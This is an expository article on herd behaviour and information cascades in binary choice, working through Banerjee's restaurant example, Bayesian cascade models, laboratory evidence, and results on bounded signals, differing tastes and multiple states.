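# Following the majority or one's own judgement: models and evidence on binary choice in populations

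## Two options, a visible majority and a private reason

People often choose between two options while seeing what others have chosen. A voter says yes or no, a farmer plants a new seed or keeps the old one, a visitor walks into one restaurant or the one next door. Each person usually also has a private reason for choosing, which may conflict with the majority's choice. Social psychologists have studied such choices in the laboratory since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch had people judge the length of lines after everyone else in the room had agreed on a wrong answer. Economists built formal models in the early 1990s to find out when copying others makes sense for someone who only wants to choose well. Mathematicians and physicists study populations whose members react to one another by simple rules. These fields sometimes use the same word for different influences, so comparing their results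 requires defining the terms first.

The standard case comes from Banerjee's (1992) *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, which credits it to an anonymous referee. Restaurants A and B are next to each other, and a hundred people arrive one at a time. Going by general reputation, the chance that A is the better restaurant is 51 per cent. Each person also has a *private signal*, which is evidence only she sees about which option is better, such as a remark from a colleague. Every signal has the same probability, p, of being right. Each person can see which restaurant the earlier diners chose, but not their signals.

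Suppose that 99 of the signals favour B, and the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner's signal favours B, but she can infer from the first diner's choice that the first signal favoured A. The two signals cancel, so she relies on general reputation and also goes to A. The third diner learns nothing from her choice, because she would have gone to A whatever her signal. He is therefore in the same position as she was and goes to A, as does everyone after him.

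The *average choice*, m, summarizes a population's choices as the mean of individual choices, with A counted as +1 and B as -1. An even split gives 0, and unanimity gives +1 or -1. If seventy people choose A and thirty choose B, m = 0.4. In Banerjee's story everyone chose A, so m = +1. If all hundred had followed their own signals, m would have been -0.98. Banerjee picked an extreme set of signals to make the loss plain, so the story doesn't show how often a crowd goes wrong when signals are typical.

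### How two signals cancel

The claim that the signals cancel rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If q is the probability that A is better before a signal arrives, then after a signal in favour of A it becomes

P(A is better) = qp / [qp + (1 - q)(1 - p)].

If p = 0.7 and the diner starts from an even chance, q = 0.5, one signal for A raises her probability that A is better to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7. A second signal, this time for B, has probability 0.3 if A is better and 0.7 if B is better, so it returns her to (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5.

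Each signal for A multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 - p), here 7/3, and each signal for B divides them by the same amount. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that only the difference between the two counts matters. Three signals for A and one for B give A the same probability as two signals for A, about 0.84. Opposing signals cancel only if they are equally accurate. A diner whose own signal for B was right 80 per cent of the time would have had odds of 4 to 1 for B against the first diner's 7 to 3 for A, and would have gone to B.

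The *social belief* is the probability an outsider would give to A being better after seeing only the choices made so far. In the restaurant story with p = 0.7, it starts at 0.51 and rises to about 0.71 when the first diner chooses A. It stays there while 99 more people follow her, because their choices reveal nothing about what they heard. An outsider who could read all hundred signals would put the odds in favour of B at more than 10^36 to 1.

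### Why go where the others go

Banerjee's diners care only about the food, not the company. They follow the majority because others may know something they don't. There are at least three other reasons to follow a majority, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) distinguish from this informational one in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

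People may *value agreement in itself*. The 1992 paper's example is bell-bottom jeans, which people wore because others did. Almost any other cut could have served the same purpose.

The option may also *be more useful when more people use it*. Driving on the right is safer where everyone else does, and a video format is more useful when it has many users because shops then stock more films for it. A driver can have this reason to follow the majority without thinking that other drivers are well informed or wanting their approval.

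Finally, *dissenters may be punished or lose reputation*. Banerjee contrasts his model with one that Scharfstein and Stein published in 1990, in which managers try to convince their employers that they are competent. A manager may copy an earlier manager's investment to look able, even when his own information is against it. Banerjee's diners herd even though they have nobody to impress and bear the full consequences of their choice.

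Two hypothetical changes help distinguish these reasons. Suppose someone privately proves to the diner that B has the better food. If she was following the majority for information, she goes to B. If she likes to eat where everyone eats, or would look odd sitting alone, she may well stay at A. Now suppose that nobody will learn where she ate. A worry about reputation disappears, but the informational reason is as strong as before. The driver's reason for keeping to the right is also unaffected by secrecy, since a collision does not depend on anyone's opinion of him. Real cases usually mix several of these reasons, and Bikhchandani and colleagues concede in their survey that most applications of the theory do.

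*Conformity* here means choosing with the majority because others do. Psychologists call it informational when the aim is to be right and normative when the aim is to fit in. The driver fits neither category well, which is a good reason to treat the payoff motive separately.

When a person's benefit depends on what others do, it no longer makes sense to ask what is best for her in isolation. The usual approach is to look for an *equilibrium*, a pattern of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only her own choice. Everyone keeping to the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping to the left. Suppose dinner at B is worth one unit more than dinner at A, but a full room is worth two units more than an empty one. Then everyone eating at A is an equilibrium, even if every diner knows that B cooks better. Banerjee's queue also has equilibria, of a slightly different kind. Other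 people's choices there affect what a diner believes but not the quality of her dinner, so the equilibrium is a set of rules, one per diner, for where to go given her signal and what she has seen.

### Signals and types

So far the diner's private reason has been a signal, but it could also be a *type*, a lasting preference for one of the two options that does not depend on what others choose. If A serves pizza and B serves noodles, a diner who loves noodles leans towards B before hearing anything about how good either restaurant is.

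A lone diner who walks past a crowded A into B may be acting on a signal or on her type. A signal is evidence about a fact, so it can be wrong, and enough better evidence will outweigh it. A type is a preference, which evidence cannot correct. A large enough discount at A, or the company of all her friends, can lead a noodle lover to eat pizza, but she still prefers noodles and has given something up, whereas a diner who drops a bad signal has lost nothing.

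The difference is clearest when people share what they know. If a large population pools its independent signals, everyone becomes nearly certain of the same answer, and anyone who still picks the other option is making a mistake. When people have different types, the noodle lovers and the pizza lovers remain divided even after sharing everything they know, and neither group is mistaken. A majority can therefore be wrong only if there is a correct answer. When people differ only in type, one can still object on welfare grounds that m = +1 leaves many of them worse off than they could have been.

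Most real choices depend on both evidence and taste. A farmer deciding whether to plant a new seed has evidence about its yield and also prefers a certain kind of bread. Someone who watches him plant it cannot tell how much he relied on the evidence, and so learns less from his decision than Banerjee's diners learn from one another.

### Herd, cascade, conformity

A *herd* is a run of people who all choose alike from some point on, for whatever reason. In an *information cascade*, a person's best choice is the same whatever her private signal is. A record of choices alone can't establish a cascade, because it doesn't show what people would have chosen with different signals. In Banerjee's story, the second diner and everyone after her are in a cascade, and the hundred diners form a herd.

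A herd can form without a cascade. If all hundred visitors love pizza, they will all go to A without copying anyone. In a subtler case, visitors do learn from each other's choices. Suppose most signals are vague rumours, but one visitor in a thousand meets a cook who tells her flatly that the fish at A is off. A long run of diners at A may then continue only because none of them met the cook. Each would have gone to B if she had, so her choice depended on her signal and there was no cascade, though the run would look the same to an observer. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress this distinction in their survey because economists have used "herding" in several senses, including Banerjee's, which is essentially the cascade. A cascade can also occur without a lasting herd, for example when one novice ignores her own signal and the next diner is a food critic who trusts his.

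Other crowds fit more than one explanation equally well. In *A Note on Restaurant Pricing and Other Examples of Social Influences*, Becker (1991) asks why a popular restaurant with a permanent queue does not raise its prices. He assumes that a typical customer's demand for a place rises with other customers' demand, and shows that this can explain both the unchanged price and why such a restaurant goes out of fashion more easily than it comes into fashion. The assumption does not specify why the customer's demand rises. She may take the queue as evidence about the food, or she may want to be where everyone is. She joins the same queue under either motive, so a count of customers gives the same m.

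More counts of the same kind will not answer this question. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, concludes that progress needs richer data, including controlled experiments and direct questions about what people prefer and expect. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) had subjects report their beliefs as well as their choices, which let them distinguish cascades from herds that were not cascades.

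In *Conformity in the lab*, Goeree and Yariv let each subject see either an informative private signal or the choices of earlier subjects who had themselves declined a signal. Those earlier choices carried no information, so a person who only wanted to be right should always have taken the signal. Subjects chose to see the earlier choices 34 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent of those then followed them. Information therefore cannot justify about three in ten decisions. Some subjects may have followed because they failed to notice that the earlier choices were uninformative, not because they liked to conform. Still, the result makes it hard to treat every follower like Banerjee's diners, who follow others because their choices carry information.

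### What it takes to move a crowd

The motive matters because it affects how a crowd responds to news. Suppose a hundred people are at A, with p = 0.7, and a newspaper prints a review in favour of B. Such reviews are right only 60 per cent of the time, so this one is weaker evidence than any single diner's signal. The next visitor knows that she can infer only one signal from the whole crowd, the first diner's. She starts from odds of about 2.4 to 1 on A, and the review brings them down to 1.6 to 1. If her own signal favours B, the odds fall to about 0.7 to 1 and she goes to B. One mediocre review is therefore enough to make private signals count again, even after a hundred people have chosen A.

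Bikhchandani and colleagues proved a general version of this in 1992: a public signal less informative than one person's private signal can break a cascade of any length. Followers add no evidence, so a cascade does not become harder to break as it grows. They argue that the other forces do strengthen with numbers, because each additional person who drives on the right, or who would frown at a dissenter, makes the practice harder to leave. Their later survey mentions surgical fashions and quack remedies as possible cases of doctors relying on colleagues' practice, and adds that a preference or pressure for conformity would have tended to stabilise such habits. Crowds held together by agreement can also collapse, but in these models a small push is enough only if people are already close to switching, as they routinely are in a cascade.

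The 1992 paper describes a New Mexico village where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None grew it in 1945, 60 per cent did by 1947, and only 3 per cent did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The speed of the reversal fits a cascade, and a strong preference for agreeing with others would have slowed it. But the numbers would be the same if each grower had tried the corn and disliked it independently, and the paper presents the case only as a possible example of a cascade.

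Fragility is also less dependable as a test than the theory suggests. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) gave some subjects a signal that was right 18 times in 21 and showed them a string of guesses by people whose signals were right 14 times in 21. However long the string, it was worth at most two of the weaker signals, which together give odds of 4 to 1. The subject's own signal gave odds of 6 to 1. One answer was slightly more likely from the start, but not by enough to make up the difference. These subjects should therefore have broken with the majority whenever their own signal contradicted it. On average, they followed the majority once it led by four guesses or more, and they would have earned more if they had never seen the others' guesses.

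A wish to fit in is a poor explanation for this, because the subjects' own guesses stayed private and they earned money only for being right. Excessive following persisted when the subjects knew that the guesses came from computers playing the rational strategy, and even when they saw the signals directly, without any guesses. March and Ziegelmeyer attribute it to mistakes in reading and weighing the evidence. A crowd that keeps its choice despite good news may therefore consist of people who want only to be right but overestimate how much the crowd knows.

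## How rational people come to ignore their own evidence

Banerjee uses the two restaurants only as an opening illustration. The model he solves has an option for every number between 0 and 1, and only one of them earns a reward. Choosing an option close to it earns nothing. Each person has probability a of receiving a signal about which option is right. The signal is correct with probability p and otherwise points to a random option. People choose in turn, and each sees what earlier people chose but not whether they had a signal. Nobody learns who was right until everyone has chosen.

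Two wrong tips never point to exactly the same spot, so two people whose tips agree must both be right. But a person without a tip copies someone who may have one, and later arrivals cannot tell a copy from a genuine match. Once two people have dug at one spot, the next person joins them even if her own tip points to a fresh spot. The chance that nobody ever finds the treasure, however long the line, is

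(1 - a)(1 - p) / [1 - a(1 - p)].

If half the people have tips and one tip in ten is right, this comes to about 0.82. If the same people had dug without watching each other, about one in twenty would have found it.

In the same year, Bikhchandani and colleagues independently published a model in which everyone receives a signal and chooses whether to adopt or reject something. They proved that the probability that a cascade has started approaches 1 as more people choose, provided that signals can take only finitely many values and nobody would be indifferent if they knew the truth. They focused mainly on how easily a herd breaks up, while Banerjee focused mainly on the information that herding wastes. The mechanism is the same in both models and is easiest to follow with two options.

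### The queue, person by person

Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better restaurant, without the slight edge that A had in Banerjee's story. A diner whose evidence is evenly balanced now follows her own signal, and the rest of the set-up is unchanged. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this version as the baseline of their survey.

The first diner has only her own signal, so she follows it, and everyone behind her can infer what it was. The second diner has two signals, his own and hers. If the signals agree, he goes where she went. If they disagree, they cancel out, and he follows his own. Either way, his choice matches his signal, so later diners can infer that one too.

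Suppose both went to A. The third diner can count two signals for A. With p = 0.7, the odds on A are 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.845. If her own signal favours B, the probability falls to 0.7, and A is still the better bet. She goes to A whatever her signal is, so she is in a cascade, and everyone after her goes to A too, as in Banerjee's story.

If the first two diners choose differently, their signals cancel. The third diner is then in the same position as the first, and the fourth in the same position as the second.

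Each pair of diners is therefore a fresh trial. Both follow correct signals with probability p², and a herd forms at the better restaurant. Both follow wrong signals with probability (1 - p)², and a herd forms at the worse one. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts again. The chance that the eventual herd is right is the share of matching pairs that are right:

p² / [p² + (1 - p)²].

For p = 0.7 this is 0.49 / 0.58, or about 0.845. A pair matches with probability p² + (1 - p)², so it takes on average 1/[p² + (1 - p)²] pairs to start a herd. The expected number of people who act on their own signals first is twice that,

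2 / [p² + (1 - p)²],

or about 3.4 people when p = 0.7. It never reaches four, because even with nearly worthless signals a pair matches about half the time. At p = 0.7, the chance that ten people pass without a cascade is 0.42 to the fifth power, about 1.3 per cent.

Diners eventually do better if they can see one another's signals. At first this makes no difference, because the choices before a cascade reveal the signals anyway. After that, every new signal adds to what the next diner knows, and a long enough run of signals for B will lead later diners to choose B instead of A. With p = 0.7, the majority of eleven signals is right 92 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 signals is wrong less than one time in 50,000. Diners who see only choices are right 84.5 per cent of the time, however long the queue grows.

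### When the evidence balances

These formulas depend on what people do when they are indifferent. In the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, indifferent people toss a coin. A second diner who follows the first to A may then have had a signal for B and chosen A because of the toss, so two matching choices are weaker evidence than two matching signals. The third diner still copies them. With this rule, herds start sooner and are right less often, with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 - p + p²)].

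| Accuracy of one signal (p) | Herd is right if indifferent people follow their own signal | Herd is right if they toss a coin | People who act on their own signal before the herd, on average (own-signal rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 3.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 2.4 |

*Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) uses a third rule, under which an indifferent person always picks the same option. If that option is A, a single choice of A at the start of the queue sets off a cascade. With p = 0.75, the herd is wrong in 4 cases out of 13 when B is better and in 1 out of 13 when A is better, which averages 19 per cent. Tossing a coin gives the same average, while following one's own signal gives 10 per cent. Cascades happen under all three rules, but the choice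 of rule can nearly double the error rate. Banerjee chose rules to keep herding to a minimum, so his herds do not depend on a convenient way of settling ties.

### The order of arrival

Suppose the first four signals are two for A and two for B. They cancel out, so a diner who saw all four would be back at even odds. If they arrive in the order A, A, B, B, the first two diners go to A and everyone follows them. If they arrive in the order B, B, A, A, everyone goes to B. These two orders are equally likely whichever restaurant is better, so chance alone decides between them and therefore where the crowd eats. In the other four possible orders, the first two diners split between the restaurants, as do the next two, so no crowd has formed when the fifth diner chooses.

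Who chooses first also matters. Suppose the first diner's signal is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent. The second diner defers to her even if his signal disagrees, and so does the rest of the queue. The herd is then right 71 per cent of the time instead of about 84, because it relies on one signal instead of two. Putting a slightly better-informed diner first has made almost everyone worse off. If she had come second, both her choice and the first diner's would have revealed their signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the most respected judges from swaying the others.

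### The information externality

Everyone in the queue chooses rationally. The third diner does best for herself by following the first two, but this harms the people behind her, who never learn what her own signal was. Economists call an uncompensated effect on others an externality, and Banerjee calls this one the herd externality. If she had followed her own signal, she would have run a greater risk of a bad dinner, but the people behind her would have learned from her choice.

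Banerjee shows that a large population may do better if the first few people cannot see one another's choices. When a hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, each with a private signal that is right with probability p = 0.7, about 84 on average pick the better one. If the first eleven choose without seeing one another's choices, they make 7.7 right choices on average instead of 8.8. But everyone after them can infer eleven signals from those choices, and the total rises to about 92.

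Rewards for originality have a similar effect. If the first person to find the right option gets a larger prize, as in academic research, people keep following their own signals for longer, though in Banerjee's model they still join a large enough crowd. Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, work out which behaviour would maximize the discounted sum of everyone's payoffs. They find that herds should still form, but less readily, because at some point a person would lose more by experimenting than later people would gain.

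### How little news is enough

With p = 0.7 and the own-signal rule, the social belief can take only five values: 0.155, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.845. Each choice moves it up or down by one signal until it reaches either end, after which further choices don't change it. A crowd of a thousand at A therefore reflects a net balance of only two signals. A review in favour of B that is exactly as reliable as one diner's signal lowers the belief to 0.7. A diner with a signal for B is then indifferent and follows that signal, which ends the cascade.

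Under the coin-toss rule, the belief stops at about 0.753, barely above the 0.7 that a single signal provides. News weaker than one private signal can therefore break a cascade in the 1992 model, and a review that is right only 57 per cent of the time is enough. Under the own-signal rule, the news must be at least as strong as one signal.

Fragility has an advantage, since wrong herds break up too. In a numerical example with p = 0.75 from the 1992 paper, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 per cent of the time if no public news arrives. An average of one news item per thousand people raises this to 86 per cent, and ten raise it to 98. But news can do harm if it comes too early. If a public signal slightly more accurate than a private one is released before anyone has chosen, everyone follows it, as they would a slightly better-informed leader, and their choices reveal none of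 their private signals. Once a cascade has begun, choices have already stopped revealing private signals, so everyone gains from more news.

The same paper uses fragility to explain fads. Suppose that after the hundredth person there is a 5 per cent chance that the better option has changed, and nobody can tell whether it has. With p = 0.9, the crowd switches to the other option more than 9 per cent of the time. Behaviour changes more often than the better option does because people had little reason to trust the original herd.

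### The assumptions behind the argument

The third diner ignores her signal because she can infer two signals against it from the first two diners' choices. To do that, she has to know the order in which everyone chose, that the first two wanted the same thing from a dinner as she does, and that they reasoned correctly. Her own choice then reveals nothing about her signal, because she has only two restaurants to choose from and no other way to share what she heard.

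*A finer choice* can prevent a cascade. Suppose each diner, instead of picking a restaurant, announces any number between 0 and 1 and earns more the closer it is to the truth, where 1 means A is better and 0 means B is better. If the penalty is the squared error, her best announcement is the exact probability she gives to A. After two signals for A, a third diner with p = 0.7 announces about 0.93 if her signal favours A and 0.7 if it favours B. The next diner can infer her signal from the number, so no cascade starts and the announcements approach the truth.

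A continuous scale does not always prevent herding, though. People on Banerjee's beach can dig anywhere, but they herd because near misses earn nothing, so a small change in belief gives them no reason to move. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that a cascade can also form at the top of a capped scale. If the scale stops at 0.75, everyone who is more confident than that announces 0.75. Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, attributes wrong herds to the externality combined with coarse choices and signals of limited strength. He concludes that permanent error is not a robust prediction but slow learning is, because people still have no reason to choose in a way that informs others.

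People can settle on the worse option even when they see others' outcomes as well as their choices. Suppose every diner reports how good her dinner was. Dinner at A is worth either 1 or -1, and dinner at B either 2 or -2. If A turns out to be good and B looks doubtful, nobody has a reason to try B. Even if B is worth 2, diners may never find out.

Cheredina and Lukyanov study a public test that can prove one option right but can never prove it wrong, with a bounty for whoever finds the proof. In their example with p = 0.75, the overall error rate falls from 19 per cent to 7. Wrong herds disappear when the other option is better, but become more common when the provable option is better, rising from about 8 per cent to 14. This increase happens because a person with a favourable signal now runs the test, and an unlucky failure lowers the social belief from 0.75 to 0.6, where two unfavourable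 signals can turn the crowd the wrong way.

Knowing the order of earlier choices matters little in the binary queue as long as people see how many chose each option, because only the difference between the two counts is relevant. The order matters more when they see only one count. For example, a buyer can see how many people own a certain electric car but not how many considered it and decided against it. The survey describes a model of this kind in which a cascade of rejection cannot start, and in a large population a cascade of adoption forms almost surely, whether or not the product is good.

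The externality can even reverse when people don't know how long a run has lasted. In *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026), people see only how many of their last few predecessors took a risky option. A few people know whether it is good, and some give up so little by taking it that they always do. When uninformed people join a run, they make it longer. A longer run has usually passed more informed people, who would have broken it if the option were bad, so a newcomer who sees part of it has better evidence. As long as people see at least two predecessors, imitation makes herds more informative, and the equilibrium with the most imitation is the best for everyone. The effect can go the other way if people first hear of the option by seeing others take it, most give up little by taking it, and few are informed.

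People in the queue also cannot choose when to move. If they can, and if the accuracy of each person's signal is private, they may all wait for someone else to go first. In Zhang's 1997 model, the best-informed person is the first to stop waiting, and everyone else immediately copies that person's choice, so the whole herd relies on one signal.

*Common knowledge of rationality* means that everyone reasons correctly, knows that everyone else does, and so on. The fourth diner needs it to infer that the third diner's choice reveals nothing about that diner's own evidence. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin instead consider people who treat every earlier choice as independent evidence. According to *Learning to Unlearn* (2025), naive and rational cascades in the binary model both start with the third person, after two matching choices. But naive confidence keeps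 growing as more people make the same choice. After ten diners choose A with p = 0.7, a rational observer gives odds of 5.4 to 1 on A, and a naive one gives about 4,800 to 1. Both groups make the same choices, but a review that would end the rational cascade has no effect on the naive one. Eyster and Rabin find that naive people can herd on a wrong answer even where rational people never would, and that watching others can leave them worse off on average.

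Smaller misjudgements can be harmless. In Bohren's (2016) model, some people act only on their own signals, and the others have to guess how common such people are. If the guess is roughly right, the others eventually learn the truth. If they greatly overestimate how common such people are, they can become certain of the wrong option, and if they greatly underestimate it, they keep changing their minds.

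People who follow their own signals regardless of the crowd help those behind them in the queue. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) calculate how many such people are needed if nobody can tell who they are. There must be enough of them to break wrong cascades, but each extra one adds a risk of error by ignoring what others chose. The best policy is for the person in position t to ignore the crowd with a probability proportional to 1/t. When p = 2/3, roughly the first 35 people should all follow their own signals, and around position 350 one person in ten should. The chance of a wrong choice then falls towards zero, at about 12/t for large t.

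The argument also requires that all diners have the same tastes and that no signal is strong enough to outweigh the crowd.

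## When private evidence or differing tastes keep a herd from forming

In the queue example so far, every signal was right with the same probability p, so no diner's evidence could outweigh the crowd's. Real evidence varies in strength. One diner may have overheard a vague remark, while another has talked to the cook. Whether a crowd can settle on the worse restaurant depends on the strongest signals anyone might receive, even if those signals are very rare.

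In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues give two examples in which a signal is a number s between 0 and 1, and high numbers favour A. A diner updates her odds that A is better by multiplying them by the ratio of the density of s if A is better to its density if B is better.

In the *bounded* example, the density of the signal s is 1/2 + s if A is better and 3/2 - s if B is better. The ratio of the first density to the second rises from 1/3 at s = 0 to 3 at s = 1, so the signal can never make a diner who starts at even odds more than 75 per cent sure that either restaurant is better.

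In the *unbounded* example, the densities are 2s and 2 - 2s. Their ratio, s/(1 - s), can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to 0. A diner with s = 0.999 is 99.9 per cent sure of A.

Signals are bounded if they always leave a person who starts at even odds some fixed distance short of certainty, and unbounded if they can bring her arbitrarily close to certainty in either direction. The definition doesn't restrict how strong the typical signal is, so unbounded signals can still be nearly uninformative on average.

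Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that when everyone has the same tastes and only two states of the world are possible (A is better, or B is), the population is sure to learn the truth eventually if and only if signals are unbounded.

### What one contrary choice reveals

The unbounded example shows why. By Smith and Sørensen's formulas, each diner who chooses A adds 2 to the odds on A, so ten such diners raise the odds from 1 to 21. The eleventh diner will go to B only if her signal is below 1/22. If she does, the odds become slightly more than 2 to 1 on B, and they would be about the same if a thousand diners had chosen A before her. She saw all the earlier choices, had her own signal as well, and still chose B, so anyone who knows less than she does should now favour B too.

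Such breaks are much more common when the crowd is wrong. Suppose the first n diners have all gone to A. The next diner goes to B with probability 1/[4(n + 1)²] if A is better, and roughly 1/n if B is better. When A is better, the probability of a break falls fast enough for the run to last for ever, and the chance that every diner, including the first, goes to the better restaurant is 2/π, or about 64 per cent. When B is better, the probability falls so slowly that the run is certain to end.

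The general proof does not depend on these densities. It starts from the fact that the social belief must converge. An outsider cannot expect her belief to rise or fall on average, because she would already have made any change she could foresee. A quantity with this property is a martingale, and a martingale confined between 0 and 1 must converge.

If the belief settled at 0.9, some diners would still go to B because signals are unbounded, and they would do so more often if B were better. Their choices would keep giving the outsider evidence of roughly constant quality until she became certain. The belief therefore cannot settle at 0.9 or anywhere else short of certainty. It cannot settle at certainty in the wrong option, because a correct user of Bayes' rule who is 99.9 per cent sure is wrong only one time in a thousand. Contrary choices must also stop at some point, since each would move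 the belief back to one half or beyond, and the result is a correct herd without a cascade.

The proof assumes that people maximize expected payoff. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe an exception in which people do not know how accurate others' signals are and guard against the worst case. Such people may stay with a wrong crowd even if signals are unbounded, because they fear that its members were very well informed.

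### Herds that never become cascades

With bounded signals the argument fails, because a sufficiently one-sided social belief outweighs every possible signal. But the belief may never become that one-sided. In the bounded example, successive choices of A raise the odds on A from 1 to 1.67, 2.14, 2.46 and 2.66, and ten choices raise them to 2.98. The odds approach 3 but never reach it. The strongest signals for B divide the odds by almost 3, so there is always some chance that the next diner will choose B.

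That chance shrinks quickly. After ten diners at A it is about 0.4 per cent if B is better, and each further diner at A cuts it by more than a third. The run can therefore last for ever even though A is the worse restaurant. Smith and Sørensen call this a *limit cascade*. Choices settle, sometimes on the wrong option, and the social belief approaches but never reaches a value short of certainty. Unlike in a true cascade, there is always some possible signal that would have made a person choose differently.

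In this example the belief ends near 0.75 or 0.25, so the herd is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for a diner who relied on her signal alone. More generally, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that choices can never provide more evidence than two of the strongest possible signals. Bounded signals that vary continuously can produce either a limit cascade or a cascade proper.

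Researchers cannot tell from data whether extremely strong signals are very rare or nonexistent, and Bikhchandani and colleagues regard the choice between these assumptions as largely a matter of convenience. The mathematical guarantee of learning therefore matters less in practice than how long learning takes.

### Certain in the end, but slow

In the unbounded example, the chance that the first N diners all go to the worse restaurant is about 1/(πN), or roughly 1 in 314 for the first hundred. Every such run eventually ends, but the average length of a wrong opening run is infinite because the chance of a long run falls so slowly as N grows. Even a correct crowd provides less information than its members' signals would. A hundred diners in a row at A put the odds that A is better at 201 to 1, whereas a hundred visible signals would typically put them above 10^30 to 1.

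Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, studied how fast people learn from unbounded signals in general. They measured learning by the logarithm of the odds on the better option. This grows in proportion to the number of people if they can see one another's signals, but always more slowly if they see only choices, although some signal distributions bring it arbitrarily close to proportional growth.

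Signals that follow a normal distribution are much worse. Suppose they are centred on +1 if A is better and on -1 if B is better, with standard deviation σ. For large t, the log odds on the better option are close to

(2√2/σ) × √(ln t).

With σ = 2, a single signal is right 69 per cent of the time. After a million choices, the formula gives odds of roughly 200 to 1. Seeing about eleven signals directly would give the same odds on average.

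The expected time until the last mistake is infinite when private signals are normally distributed, but finite if strong signals are common enough. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also show that the crowd is very unlikely to reverse itself many times, whatever the signals. Learning is slow because the crowd may stay wrong for a very long time before anyone has the evidence to correct it, so over any realistic period it may look just like a crowd in a cascade.

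### When tastes differ

Differing tastes, like strong signals, can keep people learning. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2006), in *Social learning with private and common values*, gave each person a private taste as well as a signal. They found that under weak conditions the choices always reveal the true state as the number of people grows.

Suppose again that signals are bounded and right with probability p = 0.7. The better restaurant's food is worth 1 and the worse one's is worth 0. Each diner also has a personal taste worth up to 1 in favour of A or B, with all values equally likely. The probability that she goes to A then equals her belief that A is better.

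After two choices that reveal signals for A, a diner without such tastes would go to A whatever her own signal. When diners have these tastes, those whose signal favours A go there with probability 0.93, and those whose signal favours B with probability 0.7. Overall, 86 per cent go to A if it is better and 77 per cent if it is not. Choices still carry information because some noodle lovers are close to indifferent between the two restaurants, so their signals determine where they go.

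The population can even learn the truth without forming a herd. If tastes are spread twice as widely, a quarter of diners go on choosing B after everyone knows that A has the better food, and m settles at 0.5. Before then, beliefs may favour the wrong state for a long time and then shift suddenly, according to the abstract of the paper's working version, *Social learning with private and common values* (2003).

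Other differences in taste can stop learning altogether. Smith and Sørensen's result can be illustrated with Texas drivers choosing between a high road and a low road. One leads to Houston and the other to Dallas, but nobody is sure which is which. Seventy per cent of drivers want to reach Houston and the rest want Dallas. If everyone else knew the way, a newcomer could identify the Houston road because it would be busier.

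Before drivers get that far, however, they may stop learning anything from the traffic. Suppose that Houston drivers care equally about both mistakes, while Dallas drivers gain twice as much from taking the high road when it leads to Dallas as from taking the low road when the low road does. With a bounded signal distribution that Smith and Sørensen use, drivers stop learning from the traffic once the social belief that the high road leads to Houston is 3/8.

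| Drivers | Take the low road if it leads to Dallas | Take the low road if it leads to Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for Houston (70 per cent) | 90% | 94.5% |
| Bound for Dallas (30 per cent) | 70% | 59.5% |
| All drivers | 84% | 84% |

Both groups of drivers respond sensibly to their signals, but their responses cancel out in the total, so an outsider who cannot see where drivers are going learns nothing from counting them. Smith and Sørensen call this *confounded learning*. It differs from a cascade because private signals still affect choices, and from a herd because both roads stay in use for ever.

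Beliefs don't have to start exactly at such a point, because those near it tend to move towards it. In this example, when drivers start from even odds, their beliefs reach that point 44 per cent of the time. Otherwise each group herds on its own road, and two times in five both groups are on the wrong one.

The two results differ because Goeree and colleagues assume that the same news moves everyone's preference in the same direction. In their model, good news about A makes A more attractive to everyone, including people who still prefer B, so A's share is higher when A is better. In the Texas roads example, news that the high road leads to Houston attracts one group and repels the other. Smith and Sørensen prove that confounded learning requires at least two types with opposed preferences of this kind.

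When tastes vary widely, someone is always close enough to indifference for a weak signal to change their choice, which prevents a cascade. Neither widely varied tastes nor unbounded signals prevent opposed responses from cancelling out. With more than two options and unbounded signals, though, the responses would have to cancel out in the shares of people choosing several different options at once, which happens only by coincidence.

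### More than two possible states

So far only two states were possible. With three or more, even people with identical tastes and very strong signals can get stuck. Chen's *Herding with Multiple States* (2026) gives an example in which investors decide whether to buy an asset that may be undervalued (state 1), fairly valued (state 2) or overvalued (state 3). Buying gains 1 in state 1, where investors expect a rebound, and in state 3, where they expect a bubble, but loses 1 in state 2. Each investor's signal is the number of the true state plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1.

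A very low signal makes an investor almost certain of state 1, and a very high one almost certain of state 3. No signal can do the same for state 2, fair value, because every number near 2 is also fairly likely in the other states. If all three states are equally likely beforehand, the odds of fair value start at 1 to 2, and even the most favourable signal raises them only to about 0.82 to 1, which is still less than even. Everyone therefore buys whatever their signal, so their choices reveal nothing, and they are all wrong in the third of cases where the state is 2.

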